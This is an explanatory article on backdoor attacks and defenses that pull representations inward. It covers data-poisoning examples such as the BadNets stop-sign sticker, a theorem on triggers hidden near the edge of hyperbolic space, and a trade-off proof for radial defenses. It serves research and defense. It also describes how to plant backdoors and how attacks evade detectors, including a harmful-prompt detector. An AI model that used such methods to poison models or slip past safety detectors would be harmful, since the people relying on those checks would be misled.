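# Backdoor defenses that pull representations inward, and what they cost in model sensitivity

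## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to pull a representation inward?

A backdoor is behavior that an attacker hides in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Defenders can search the training data for planted examples, retrain the model on clean data, or remove suspicious neurons. Other defenses change the numbers that the model computes from an input, either by moving them toward a center or by limiting their size. This is meant to weaken the trigger's effect while preserving the model's other behavior. *Geometry-Aware Backdoor Attacks* (Baheri, 2025) proves that some of these defenses must also disturb the model on clean inputs if the model is built in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits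 tree-like data.

### Planting a backdoor and measuring it

The standard example is a stop sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) played the part of a dishonest firm hired to train a traffic-sign detector. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each stop sign in a set of training pictures and changed the label to "speed limit". Then they trained the detector on these and the normal pictures, without altering its architecture. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and it labeled 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

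An attacker can succeed with very little poisoned data. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, planted a patch trigger in only 0.3% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The resulting model scored 94.7% on clean images, the same as a model without a backdoor, and the trigger worked every time. Some attacks change only the labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied one that changes 3% of them. It made the model assign 99.7% of triggered images from one class to the attacker's class, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by about three points.

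These results use two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with a trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts only inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's. This is sensible because a model that labels a stickered speed-limit sign "speed limit" is correct, even if that is the attacker's chosen class. Even with this restriction, the rate can be above zero without a backdoor. Dey and Islam trained a model on entirely correct labels, and it still classified 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats, because it confuses some dogs with cats even without the trigger. For trucks and deer, the figure was 0.1%.

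Evaluating a defense also requires a third measure, recovered accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that the defended model assigns to their true class. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls it robust accuracy, and *BDFirewall* (2025) calls it "poisoned sample accuracy". Attack success and recovered accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to neither the attacker's target class nor their true class.

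A repaired model can still mislabel many triggered images after its attack success rate falls. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of 33 backdoored image models to disarm their triggers. On average, the attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Recovered accuracy, the share of triggered images labelled correctly, rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. More than a quarter of the triggered images therefore got a label that was neither the attacker's nor the correct one. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that the trigger itself may cause some of these errors because it distorts the picture. Even so, the attack success rate alone makes the repair look more complete than it was.

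### Representations, distance and sensitivity

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. Each number is an activation, the output of one neuron. In image networks, neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the picture form a channel. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry.

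The representation (3, 4) has a norm, or length, of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Other measures of its size are the sum of its entries' absolute values, which is 7, and the largest of those values, which is 4. A defense measures distance from a point called the center, which is often the origin, (0, 0). A defender could also use the average of some clean representations as the center. If those were (1, 2), (3, 0) and (5, 4), the center would be (3, 2), and (3, 4) would be 2 away from it instead of 5.

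Sensitivity is how much the model's output changes per unit of movement in a given direction. Suppose the next layer computes a score of 3x + 0.5y. Moving one unit along the first axis changes the score by 3, and moving one unit along the second changes it by 0.5, so the same distance has six times the effect along the first axis. The Lipschitz constant is the maximum sensitivity over all directions, so the output never changes by more than this constant times the distance moved. For this score it is √(3² + 0.5²), or about 3.04. A low Lipschitz constant guarantees that small movements change the output only a little, but they may not change it at all. Guaranteeing some change requires a lower bound on sensitivity, which Baheri assumes along the line to the center.

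### Four operations on the same vector

The table below applies the four operations to the vector (3, 4), with the center at the origin. The second column shows the resulting vector, and the third shows its score under 3x + 0.5y, which was originally 11. The last column shows the result for (1.5, 2), a shorter vector in the same direction.

| Operation | (3, 4) becomes | Score, from 11 | (1.5, 2) becomes |
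|---|---|---|---|
| Scale the whole vector by one half | (1.5, 2) | 5.5 | (0.75, 1) |
| Clip the norm at 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | 8.8 | unchanged |
| Cap each activation at 3.5 | (3, 3.5) | 10.75 | unchanged |
| Halve the vertical component only | (3, 2) | 10 | (1.5, 1) |

Scaling and norm clipping keep a vector on the same ray from the center and move it by an amount that depends only on its distance from the center. A defense with this property is a radial defense, and its radial profile is the function that gives the size of the movement at each distance. For scaling by one half, the profile is half the distance. For clipping at 4, it is zero up to a distance of 4 and the distance minus 4 after that. An activation cap is not radial because it shrinks some entries and leaves others alone, which changes the vector's direction. Shrinking a vector along a single direction also turns it, so that isn't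 radial either.

A defender would pick the vertical direction in this example because the trigger pushes representations that way. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Karayalçin and colleagues find the trigger direction by computing each image's representation with and without the trigger and averaging the differences over a set of images. If the trigger shifts one image by (1, 3) and another by (−1, 3), the average shift is (0, 3). They then rescale it to length one, which gives the direction r = (0, 1). A defender can remove this direction from a representation, which would turn (3, 4) into (3, 0). The paper does this in the weights themselves, replacing each relevant weight matrix W by W − rrᵀW, so that the layer can no longer add anything along r.

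Computing r this way requires the trigger, though, which a real defender seldom has. Karayalçin and colleagues say they do not intend the method as a defense. Scaling, clipping and capping require no knowledge of the trigger, which is a large part of their appeal. But they work only if the trigger makes representations unusually large or pushes them unusually far out.

### Do triggers produce large activations?

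In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign detectors, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker that triggers the backdoor was present. They strengthened these neurons' responses by multiplying their incoming weights, and retrained the final layers for Swedish signs. With a multiplier of 20, accuracy on stickered signs dropped from 61.6% to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean signs dropped from 74.9% to 68.3%. This early evidence suggested that larger activations make a backdoor stronger, so a natural defense to try was making activations smaller.

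Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect directly in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a workshop paper that went online in 2020. They trained a network on German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger and drew histograms of the norms in its final convolutional layer, with and without the trigger. The trigger raised the highest norm whether they measured it by the sum of the entries, ordinary length or the largest single entry. The largest single entry rose most, which suggests that the trigger acted through a few very active neurons.

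Xu and colleagues used this to decide which neurons to delete. They began with a threshold of about 32, the largest activation that clean images produced, but the attack still worked well. They had to lower the threshold to 7 to cut the attack success rate from 81.61% to 48.42%, which also reduced clean accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. At a threshold of 6, attack success was 42.99% and clean accuracy was 91.38%. The trigger did enlarge activations in this network, but no threshold cleanly separated its effect from normal activity. This result comes from one network with one simple trigger.

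*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation of why backdoors should produce large activations, and bases its learned activation caps on it. Birds come in many species and poses, so a model has to recognize them from features that vary. The trigger is the same in every poisoned image, and the model overfits to it. The paper makes this argument precise for a simple linear model. Suppose the model classifies every training example as labeled, with a margin of at least τ over any other class. A clean stop sign then scores at least τ higher for "stop" than for "speed limit". When the attacker adds a sticker and changes the label to "speed limit", the same sign must score at least τ higher for "speed limit" than for "stop". The sticker alone therefore has to change the difference between the two scores by at least 2τ.

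This argument works well for the model's final scores but is weaker for its internal activations, because a modest activation with a large weight can produce the same swing. Large activations are common in backdoored models, but measurements by Tajalli and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can work without them. They compared ten attacks by how much the trigger changed the most responsive channel in the final convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, the change ranged from about 2 to 413, with the highest value coming from an attack that writes its backdoor directly into a single channel per layer. The Narcissus attack succeeded on 98.9% of triggered images with a change of only 2.15. Channel Lipschitz constants are no more reliable as a warning sign. For one attack optimized to be inconspicuous in the weights, the largest upper bound on any channel was 3.60, lower than the clean model's 6.09.

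### The Poincaré ball

In hyperbolic models, which are meant for hierarchies, distance from the center represents depth in the hierarchy. In a vocabulary, for example, "animal" stands above "dog" and "dog" above "poodle". Hierarchies widen quickly. If the root of a tree has three children and every other node has two, there are 3 nodes at the first level, 6 at the second and 1,536 at the tenth. The room available at a given distance from the root grows much more slowly on a flat sheet of paper, where a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63. In hyperbolic space the circumference is 2π sinh(r), which grows exponentially and reaches about 69,000 at radius 10, so the tree fits without crowding.

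Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, placed the nouns of WordNet, a large English dictionary database organized by meaning, in hyperbolic space. When they ranked candidates by distance, true relations had an average rank of about 5 in a five-dimensional hyperbolic space, compared with about 1,157 in a 200-dimensional flat space.

They worked in the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space that fits all of it inside an ordinary ball of radius 1. The distance between two points u and v is

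d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) ),

where ‖u‖ is the ordinary norm. Near the edge the terms in the denominator approach zero, so distances grow without limit and no point ever reaches the boundary. General terms fit naturally near the center, from where everything is fairly close, and specific ones near the edge.

Setting u to the center simplifies the formula. A point at ordinary (Euclidean) radius r lies at a hyperbolic distance of 2 artanh(r), or ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), from the center. This distance is 1.10 at r = 0.5, 2.94 at r = 0.9, and 5.29 at r = 0.99. A defender who pulls points inward therefore has to specify which distance they are reducing. For a point at r = 0.9, halving the Euclidean radius moves it to 0.45 and removes about two-thirds of its hyperbolic distance, while halving the hyperbolic distance moves it only to about 0.63.

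### Moving clean representations, or merging them

Pulling representations inward can harm how a model handles clean inputs, either by moving their representations or by making different representations harder to tell apart. These two harms often occur together, but one can be large while the other is zero.

Scaling by one half moves every clean representation except one already at the center, but it loses no information, because a later layer could double everything and recover the original. Even without the doubling, a classifier that compares weighted sums such as 3x + 0.5y would choose the same class as before, because all its scores would halve together. By contrast, norm clipping with a limit of 4 leaves every shorter vector unchanged but sends both (3, 4) and (6, 8) to (2.4, 3.2), and no later layer can separate them. Similarly, if "dog" and "poodle" lie on the same ray from the center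 of a Poincaré ball, both beyond the limit, clipping puts them at the same point.

Baheri's theorem gives a minimum for how far certain defenses shift clean representations and how much the output changes as a result. It does not show that any two inputs become indistinguishable. Clean accuracy is a coarse measure of both effects, because it changes only when the model's top choice switches between right and wrong. A defense can therefore shift every score the model produces without changing clean accuracy.

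## Why can a trigger hide near the edge of hyperbolic space?

Near the edge of the Poincaré ball, two points can be very close in ordinary distance but far apart in hyperbolic distance. Baheri argues that an attacker can exploit this mismatch. A trigger could move a representation a long way as measured by a hyperbolic model, while a detector that uses ordinary distance registers almost no change. Theorem 1 of Baheri's 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper gives the exact size of the mismatch, and the mathematics is sound. The paper also reports that an attack based on this idea did better than a simpler one, but that experiment is much weaker evidence, mainly because the attacked classifier also used ordinary distances.

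### The size of an outward step

Theorem 1 deals with a trigger that pushes a representation straight outward, along the ray from the center, by a hyperbolic distance s. Let r be the representation's ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the center. A tiny Euclidean step dr along the ray has the hyperbolic length

ds = 2 dr / (1 − r²).

The factor 2/(1 − r²), known as the conformal factor, equals 2 at the center and grows without limit toward the edge. Integrating from the old radius r to the new radius r′ gives

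s = 2 artanh(r′) − 2 artanh(r), and so r′ = tanh(artanh(r) + s/2).

By the addition formula for tanh, r′ = (r + t)/(1 + rt), where t = tanh(s/2). Subtracting r leaves the Euclidean size of the step:

r′ − r = (1 − r²) tanh(s/2) / (1 + r tanh(s/2)).

For a hyperbolic step of 1, tanh(s/2) is about 0.462, which is the Euclidean size of the step if it starts at the center. At r = 0.5, the numerator is 0.75 × 0.462 = 0.347 and the denominator is 1.231, so the size is 0.28. At r = 0.95, the numerator is 0.045 and the size is 0.03, about 15 times smaller than at the center.

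Baheri also does the calculation in reverse, fixing the Euclidean size of the step and finding its hyperbolic length. The hyperbolic length is at least the Euclidean size divided by 1 − r, the distance to the edge. The table shows both calculations.

| Euclidean radius r | Hyperbolic distance from center | Euclidean size of a hyperbolic step of 1 | Hyperbolic length of a Euclidean step of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
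| 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 | 2.51 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 3.66 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

How fast the effect grows depends on how the starting point's position is measured. Very near the edge, halving the Euclidean distance to it roughly halves the Euclidean size of the step. The step shrinks exponentially with hyperbolic distance d from the center, because 1 − r² is approximately 4e^(−d) when d is large. Each further unit of hyperbolic distance divides the step's Euclidean size by about 2.7.

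### What a Euclidean detector registers

Suppose a defender scores each representation by its Euclidean distance from the average clean representation, and flags high scores. The score can't change by more than the Euclidean distance the representation moves, so this detector has a Lipschitz constant of 1. An outward hyperbolic step of 1 could raise the score by up to 0.46 at the center, but by no more than about 0.03 at r = 0.95. If the defender sets the threshold at a rise of 0.1, the detector will miss every such step from r = 0.95.

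For a detector with Lipschitz constant L, these limits are L times as large. Baheri also gives a limit of 2Lw tanh(s/2) on the change in score for all representations within a Euclidean distance w of the edge, which is 0.046L when w = 0.05 and s = 1. This limit approaches zero as w does, which is why a trigger can hide near the edge.

The theorem assumes a fixed Lipschitz constant L, though, and a defender can choose a detector with a larger one. Clean representations between hyperbolic distances 3.66 and 4.66 from the center occupy a band only about 0.03 thick in Euclidean terms. If the defender divides differences in radius by that thickness, a hyperbolic step of 1 across the band changes the score by about 1. This detector has a Lipschitz constant of about 32, so it is consistent with the theorem. The same scaling would cause many false alarms near the center, where normal variation in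 radius can be much larger. The scaling therefore has to vary with position, and measuring hyperbolic distance is a systematic way to do that.

An attacker gains from the mismatch only if the model responds to hyperbolic distance and the detector doesn't. If the classifier also has a moderate Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance, a step that barely changes the detector's score also barely changes the classifier's output. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't imply that triggers near the edge are stronger for every kind of model.

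The theorem also does not directly describe a practical attack, because Baheri's "input" is a point in the ball, whereas an attacker normally edits a picture or a sentence. To use the theorem, the attacker would have to find an edit that moves the input's representation outward. A small movement in the ball might require a conspicuous change to the picture, which the defender could look for directly.

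### Detectors that measure hyperbolic distance

Baheri notes that the vanishing limit does not apply to detectors that are Lipschitz in hyperbolic distance. If such a detector has constant L, an outward step of length s can change its score by at most Ls, wherever the step starts. This is only an upper limit, so a detector that gives every input the same score also satisfies it. But if the score is the hyperbolic distance from the center, an outward step of length s raises it by exactly s at every position.

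*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to detect prompts that ask image systems for harmful content, so its results don't measure how well the score would detect backdoors. The detector learns a single radius from harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose representation lies farther out. On the main test set, 98% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, and it flagged 98% of the harmful ones.

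A fixed limit on hyperbolic distance from the center would make outward triggers easier to catch near the edge than near the center. With a limit of 4, for example, an outward step of 1 from r = 0.95 takes a representation from a distance of 3.66 to 4.66, so the trigger is detected. The same step from r = 0.5 takes it from 1.10 to 2.10, well within the limit.

An attacker who knows about the detector can also aim to stay inside its radius. When Maljkovic and colleagues tested such an attack on 1,000 prompts, the share of harmful prompts the detector caught fell from 99% to 12% as they put more weight on evasion. The prompts that evaded it had lost much of their harmful meaning, which limited the damage. A backdoor attacker may have more freedom, because a trigger doesn't need to mean anything. It could move representations sideways around the center, and this detector would miss it because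 their distance from the center wouldn't change.

Converting existing detectors to hyperbolic distance has had mixed results. In *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) tried to detect images from classes that a model had not seen in training. They trained classifiers to place each image near a reference point for its class in the Poincaré ball, then computed standard outlier scores from the hyperbolic distances to those points. For models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The simplest score accepted 49.46% of unfamiliar images, compared with 58.24% for an ordinary model.

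We can't attribute all of this improvement to the change of distance measure, because the researchers also trained the model differently and gave it a hierarchy of classes. Kasarla and colleagues found no clear difference between hyperbolic and Euclidean versions of scores computed from a network's internal features. They left out scores based on Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely data vary in each direction, because those scores assume Euclidean features. A defender would have to rework a detector of that kind before using it in hyperbolic space.

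Another option is to limit the model's sensitivity. In *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks on Hadamard Manifolds*, Murari, Ghirardelli and colleagues (2026) designed networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in hyperbolic distance. On the Poincaré disk, the two-dimensional version of the ball, their classifiers were robust to hyperbolic perturbations. A trigger that moves a representation by a hyperbolic distance s can move the output of such a network by at most s, however close to the edge the representation is. A trigger that moves the representation far enough could still succeed.

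Computer arithmetic limits all of these methods because it rounds away much of the information in 1 − r² when r is close to 1. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026) measured where this becomes a problem in *hyperbolix*, a software library for hyperbolic models. With standard 32-bit numbers, the error from mapping a point into the ball and back passes about 0.03% somewhere between hyperbolic distances of 11 and 14.5 from the center. With 64-bit numbers, it passes about 0.0000015% only between distances of 19 and 24. The 32-bit version of the library uses norm clipping to keep every point within a distance of 12.6. This also restricts attackers, because a representation at distance 12 can move outward by only 0.6. Neither rounding nor clipping matters at r = 0.95, where the distance from the center is only 3.66.

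### The newsgroups experiment

Baheri tested the attack on five classes from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online posts. The classes covered computer graphics, medicine, baseball, Middle East politics and atheism. The full collection has 18,846 samples in 20 classes, according to scikit-learn's *fetch_20newsgroups* page. Baheri turned each post into a list of 50 numbers based on its words, then rescaled the lists to put half of them at distances between 0.2 and 0.5 from the center and the other half between 0.5 and 0.85.

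The model combined a classifier with an outlier detector that used two standard measures of how far a value lies from typical ones. Baheri poisoned 5% of the training data and compared two attacks. In the first, both the trigger's size and the choice of posts to poison depended on a post's position in the ball. The second, a Euclidean baseline, used a trigger of uniform size and a different rule for choosing posts.

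Averaged over three trials, the position-dependent attack succeeded on 97.0% of triggered inputs and the baseline on 62.7%. The detector caught 15.2% of the position-dependent triggers and 45.8% of the baseline's. Clean accuracy under the position-dependent attack stayed above 95%. The position-dependent attack did far better than the baseline in this setup, but it is much less clear that hyperbolic geometry was the reason.

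The biggest problem is that the classifier was an ordinary feedforward network, which took 50 numbers as input and did not compute hyperbolic distances. A Euclidean step of 0.03 near the edge may be a long way in hyperbolic space, but nothing in this network's design made it treat that step as longer than one of 0.03 near the center. The experiment therefore did not pair a hyperbolic model with a Euclidean detector, which the theorem requires for an advantage.

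The trigger also differed from the one in the theorem, which moves each representation outward along its own ray. Baheri instead added a pattern in a fixed direction, which moves some points outward and others sideways or inward. The attack changed the 50 numbers directly, so the experiment does not show that editing the words of a post could produce the same effect.

The paper's formula makes the trigger shrink toward the edge, but its description of the experiment has the trigger growing, so it is unclear which happened. This matters for the main comparison because Baheri gives the same base strength for all the experiments. If the trigger shrank, the position-dependent attack probably beat the baseline with smaller changes, and the low detection rate fits the theorem. If it grew, the attack may have succeeded more often only because it changed the data more. The low detection rate would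 then need another explanation, because larger Euclidean changes should be easier for a Euclidean detector to find.

Baheri also removed parts of the attack one at a time. Without the position-dependent size, attack success fell from 97.0% to 84.5%, which preserved about 22 points of the attack's 34-point lead over the baseline. The attack also limits the trigger to a few of the 50 numbers, which has nothing to do with curvature, and removing that limit lowered success by the same 12.5 points. Choosing the poisoned posts without regard to position lowered it by 8.8 points.

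If the edge favored the attacker, the attack's success rate should rise with distance from the center. Baheri writes in the abstract that it "increases toward the boundary", but the reported rate falls from 93.0% for radii up to 0.5 to 91.0% between 0.5 and 0.7, then rises to 97.0% beyond 0.7. Baheri gives no sample sizes or error bars, so differences of a few points may be noise. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 97.0%. With half of the posts in the central band, the average could be no higher than 95%. Baheri may have measured the overall rate and the rates by position on different sets of posts, but doesn't explain the difference.

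Even the outer band was not very close to the edge. At its outer limit, r = 0.85, a hyperbolic step of 1 has a Euclidean size of 0.09, about a third of its size at r = 0.5. The experiment did not reach r = 0.95, where the effect is much stronger. Baheri also reports only one overall detection rate for each attack, so the results don't show whether detection became less likely toward the edge, as the theorem predicts for a trigger of fixed hyperbolic length.

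Baheri acknowledges that the positions were artificial and that the attack did not use full hyperbolic operations. He recommends testing on data with a natural hyperbolic structure. Earlier work on trained hyperbolic networks gives some reason to expect smaller effects. *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* (van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes, 2024) studied small image changes that fool a model with no backdoor. In a toy problem with points on the Poincaré disk, accounting for the geometry changed which mistakes the model made. It helped some attacks and weakened others.

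The researchers then attacked image classifiers in which every layer was hyperbolic, and the geometry made little difference. Van Spengler and colleagues think this is because the attacks made such small changes that hyperbolic space is almost flat at that scale. The attacks altered only the input pixels, so the result does not rule out a larger effect on representations near the edge in later layers. But it suggests that the advantage from the formula may not carry over to a trained model.

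Baheri tested no radial defense in the experiment, so the paper's other main claim, that such defenses must also disturb the model on clean inputs, is supported only by the proof of its second theorem.

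## What does the trade-off theorem for radial defenses prove, and which defenses escape it?

A radial defense responds only to distance from the center, so it treats a triggered input exactly like a clean input at the same distance. Theorem 2 of Baheri's paper uses this to derive a minimum effect on clean inputs. If a defense pulls most triggered inputs well inward, and the strength of its pull changes only gradually with distance, it must also pull clean inputs inward and change the model's output on them. The proof is short and correct, but the minimum drops to zero for hard clipping, one of the simplest radial defenses. The theorem also doesn't cover triggers that push representations sideways or defenses that act only on suspicious inputs.

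### The theorem and its assumptions

Baheri describes a point's position by ρ = artanh(r), where r is its Euclidean radius. This is half the hyperbolic distance from the center, so a point at ρ = 1 is at a distance of 2. An outward trigger of hyperbolic length s therefore raises ρ by s/2. A radial defense moves a point from ρ to a new position m(ρ) on the same ray, no farther out than before. Its radial profile is the hyperbolic distance that the point moves:

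Δ(ρ) = 2(ρ − m(ρ)).

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The profile is Lipschitz with constant L. If two points differ by some amount in ρ, the distances that the defense moves them differ by at most L times that amount.
- The defense recovers a fraction α of the trigger with probability β. For a randomly drawn clean input X, there is a probability of at least β that the defense moves the triggered version of X inward by at least αs.
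- The model has a radial sensitivity of at least μ, which is greater than zero. If y lies inward of x on the same ray, then ‖f(y) − f(x)‖ ≥ μ d(x, y), where f is the model's list of class scores and d is hyperbolic distance.

Both α and β are greater than 0 and at most 1. The conclusion is

E‖f(M(X)) − f(X)‖ ≥ μβ(α − L/2)s,

where M(X) is the clean representation after the defense has moved it, and E is the average over clean inputs. This tells us something only if L is less than 2α, because the average change can't be negative anyway.

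### The proof

Take a clean input at position ρ. The trigger moves it to ρ + s/2. By the recovery assumption, there is a probability of at least β that the defense pulls this triggered point inward by at least αs:

Δ(ρ + s/2) ≥ αs.

The clean point and the triggered point differ by s/2 in ρ. By the Lipschitz assumption, the defense's pull on them can differ by at most L × s/2. The pull on the clean point is therefore at least

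Δ(ρ) ≥ αs − Ls/2 = (α − L/2)s.

So at least a fraction β of clean inputs move inward by at least this distance. By the sensitivity assumption, the output for each of them changes by at least μ(α − L/2)s. The change for the remaining clean inputs is at least zero, so the average change is at least βμ(α − L/2)s, which completes the proof.

Suppose a defense removes at least 80% of a trigger of length 1 for 90% of inputs, its profile has L = 0.6, and the model's radial sensitivity is at least 2. Then the defense must move at least 90% of clean inputs inward by at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the model's output on clean inputs must change by at least 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average.

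The argument works for any distribution of clean inputs. It compares each clean point only with its own triggered copy, so the Lipschitz limit has to hold only over the stretch between them. In the same way, Baheri derives a minimum of βμ²(α − L/2)²s² for the average squared change.

For a fixed fraction α of the trigger removed, the minimum is proportional to s, because removing the same fraction of a larger trigger requires a stronger pull. For an existing defense, a larger trigger doesn't raise the minimum. For example, a defense that pulls every point inward by 1 removes all of a trigger of length 1 and a quarter of a trigger of length 4. In both cases αs is 1, so the minimum is the same.

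### Three ways of pulling inward

The table compares three profiles for a trigger of length 1 and a clean point at ρ = 1, a hyperbolic distance of 2 from the center. The trigger moves the point to ρ = 1.5, at a distance of 3. All movements and gaps in the table are hyperbolic distances. The last column shows the theorem's minimum for the clean point's movement with α = 1.

| Profile | L | Clean point moves | Triggered point moves | Gap left between them | Theorem's minimum |
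|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pull of 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halving ρ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard clipping at ρ = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The constant pull moves the triggered point from a distance of 3 to 2, where the clean point was. If the classifier stays the same, it now gives the triggered input the output it used to give the clean one. But the pull also moves the clean point, from 2 to 1, so its output changes. A constant pull of 1 is possible only for points at least a distance of 1 from the center.

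Halving ρ moves the clean point to a distance of 1 and the triggered one to 1.5. The clean point moves twice as far as the theorem requires because the theorem limits α to 1, while the defense moves the triggered point by 1.5 times the trigger's length. The proof also works with α = 1.5, which raises the minimum to 1, exactly the distance the clean point moves.

Hard clipping leaves every point with ρ ≤ 1 in place and moves every point beyond that to ρ = 1. The clean point stays at a distance of 2, and the triggered point returns to that point, which completely undoes the trigger.

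### What hard clipping gives up

The bound for hard clipping, which Baheri doesn't discuss, follows from the definitions. Beyond the limit, the profile is Δ(ρ) = 2(ρ − 1), which has a slope of 2, so L = 2 and α − L/2 can't be greater than zero. A clip with a slightly softer edge, such as L = 1.8, would have a positive minimum, but for α = 1 that minimum would be only a tenth of the trigger's length. If the profile rose more steeply than 2, some points on a ray would end up closer to the center than points that started nearer to it.

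How much clipping protects depends on how far out the clean point starts. A trigger of length 1 moves a clean point from a distance of 1.6 to 2.6, and clipping at 2 removes 0.6 of that push. If the clean point is at a distance of 1 or less, the triggered copy stays within the limit and clipping does nothing. If the clean point is at 2.6, clipping moves both it and its triggered copy to 2, so the trigger has no effect but the clean point has moved by 0.6.

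The drawback, as with norm clipping in flat space, is that points beyond the limit lose their differences in radius. With a limit of 2, for example, clean points at distances of 2.5 and 4 on the same ray both end up at a distance of 2.

How serious this trade-off is depends on how widely the clean points are spread. Suppose their radii are spread evenly between 1 and 4, and the trigger has length 1. With a limit at 3, the third of the clean points beyond it lose their differences in radius. The third between 2 and 3 stay where they are, and clipping removes, on average, half the trigger's push on their triggered copies. The third between 1 and 2 get no protection. Lowering the limit to 2 gives them some, but then two-thirds of the clean points lose their differences in radius. Clipping protects well without erasing many of these differences only if most clean points lie close to the limit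 and few lie beyond it.

### The gap between a clean input and its triggered copy

Before the defense, a clean point and its triggered copy are a distance s apart. Afterward they are at m(ρ) and m(ρ + s/2), and the distance between them is 2m(ρ + s/2) − 2m(ρ), provided that the defense keeps them in order. Since 2m(ρ) = 2ρ − Δ(ρ), this is

s − [Δ(ρ + s/2) − Δ(ρ)].

This formula is not in Baheri's paper either, but it follows directly from the definitions. A defense narrows the gap only by pulling the triggered point farther than the clean one. With a Lipschitz constant of L, it can pull the triggered point at most Ls/2 farther, so a gap of at least (1 − L/2)s remains.

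An ideal defense would give both the clean and the triggered input the output that the clean input originally had. This is impossible if a gap remains and the model is sensitive to radius, because the outputs of the two defended points then differ by at least μ times the gap. By the triangle inequality, the change in the clean output plus the remaining error in the triggered output must be at least that large. With the constant pull, all the error is in the clean output, and with no defense, it is all in the triggered output. Halving ρ leaves some error in both outputs, since neither point ends up at the original distance of 2.

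The only way to avoid this error is to close the gap, which makes the model less sensitive to distance. Suppose "dog" lies at ρ = 1 and "poodle" at ρ = 1.5 on the same ray. A trigger of length 1 would move "dog" to where "poodle" lies, so a radial defense can't close the gap between "dog" and its triggered copy without also closing the gap between "dog" and "poodle". Halving ρ reduces both gaps from 1 to 0.5, and clipping at ρ = 1 reduces both to 0.

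A smooth defense multiplies very small outward movements along a ray by 1 − Δ′(ρ)/2, where Δ′(ρ) is the slope of the profile at ρ. The factor is 1 for a constant pull, 0.5 for halving ρ, and 0 for clipping when ρ is beyond the limit. A model that receives clipped representations therefore doesn't respond to movement along a ray beyond the limit, whether a trigger or a real difference between inputs causes it.

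According to Baheri's abstract, radial defenses suppress triggers "only by sacrificing useful model sensitivity". The gap formula supports this for defenses that narrow the gap, but Theorem 2 bounds the change in clean outputs, not the loss of sensitivity. Either can occur without the other. A constant pull changes the output on clean inputs but needn't reduce sensitivity, because it preserves all distances along a ray. Clipping leaves the output unchanged for clean inputs within the limit, but removes all sensitivity to distance beyond it.

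### Moving inward may not restore the label

The theorem counts a trigger as recovered once the representation has moved far enough inward, whatever class the model then assigns, so it doesn't measure recovered accuracy. A defense that sent every point to the center would completely remove every outward trigger, but the model would give every input the same label.

In practice, an image's representation can move all the way to the center and still be assigned to the attacker's class. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense for ordinary image classifiers that estimates the trigger's effect on representations and subtracts it. One version estimates this effect as the difference between the average representation of the flagged images and that of some clean ones. When only one image has been flagged, subtracting the difference moves that image's representation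 exactly onto the clean average. For one attack, the model assigned the clean average itself to the attacker's class, so the recovered accuracy for the first flagged image was zero.

A change in output may not be an error either. The theorem gives a minimum change in the whole list of class scores, whereas accuracy depends only on which score is highest. If the list changes by 0.9, as in the earlier example, the difference between any two scores can change by at most 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, so an input whose top class leads by 2 would keep its label. The actual change may be larger than the theorem's minimum and cause errors, but the theorem doesn't show how many. The change could also correct a mistake.

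### Is the model sensitive to distance everywhere?

The sensitivity assumption is demanding because it requires the model's outputs at any two points on a ray to differ by at least μ times the distance between those points. If the outputs are probabilities, no single positive μ can work throughout the Poincaré ball, because two lists of probabilities can differ by at most √2 while hyperbolic distances grow without limit. If clean representations lie up to a hyperbolic distance of 5 from the center and the assumption has to hold all the way to the center, μ can be at most √2/5, or about 0.28. The raw scores that the model converts into probabilities have no such limit.

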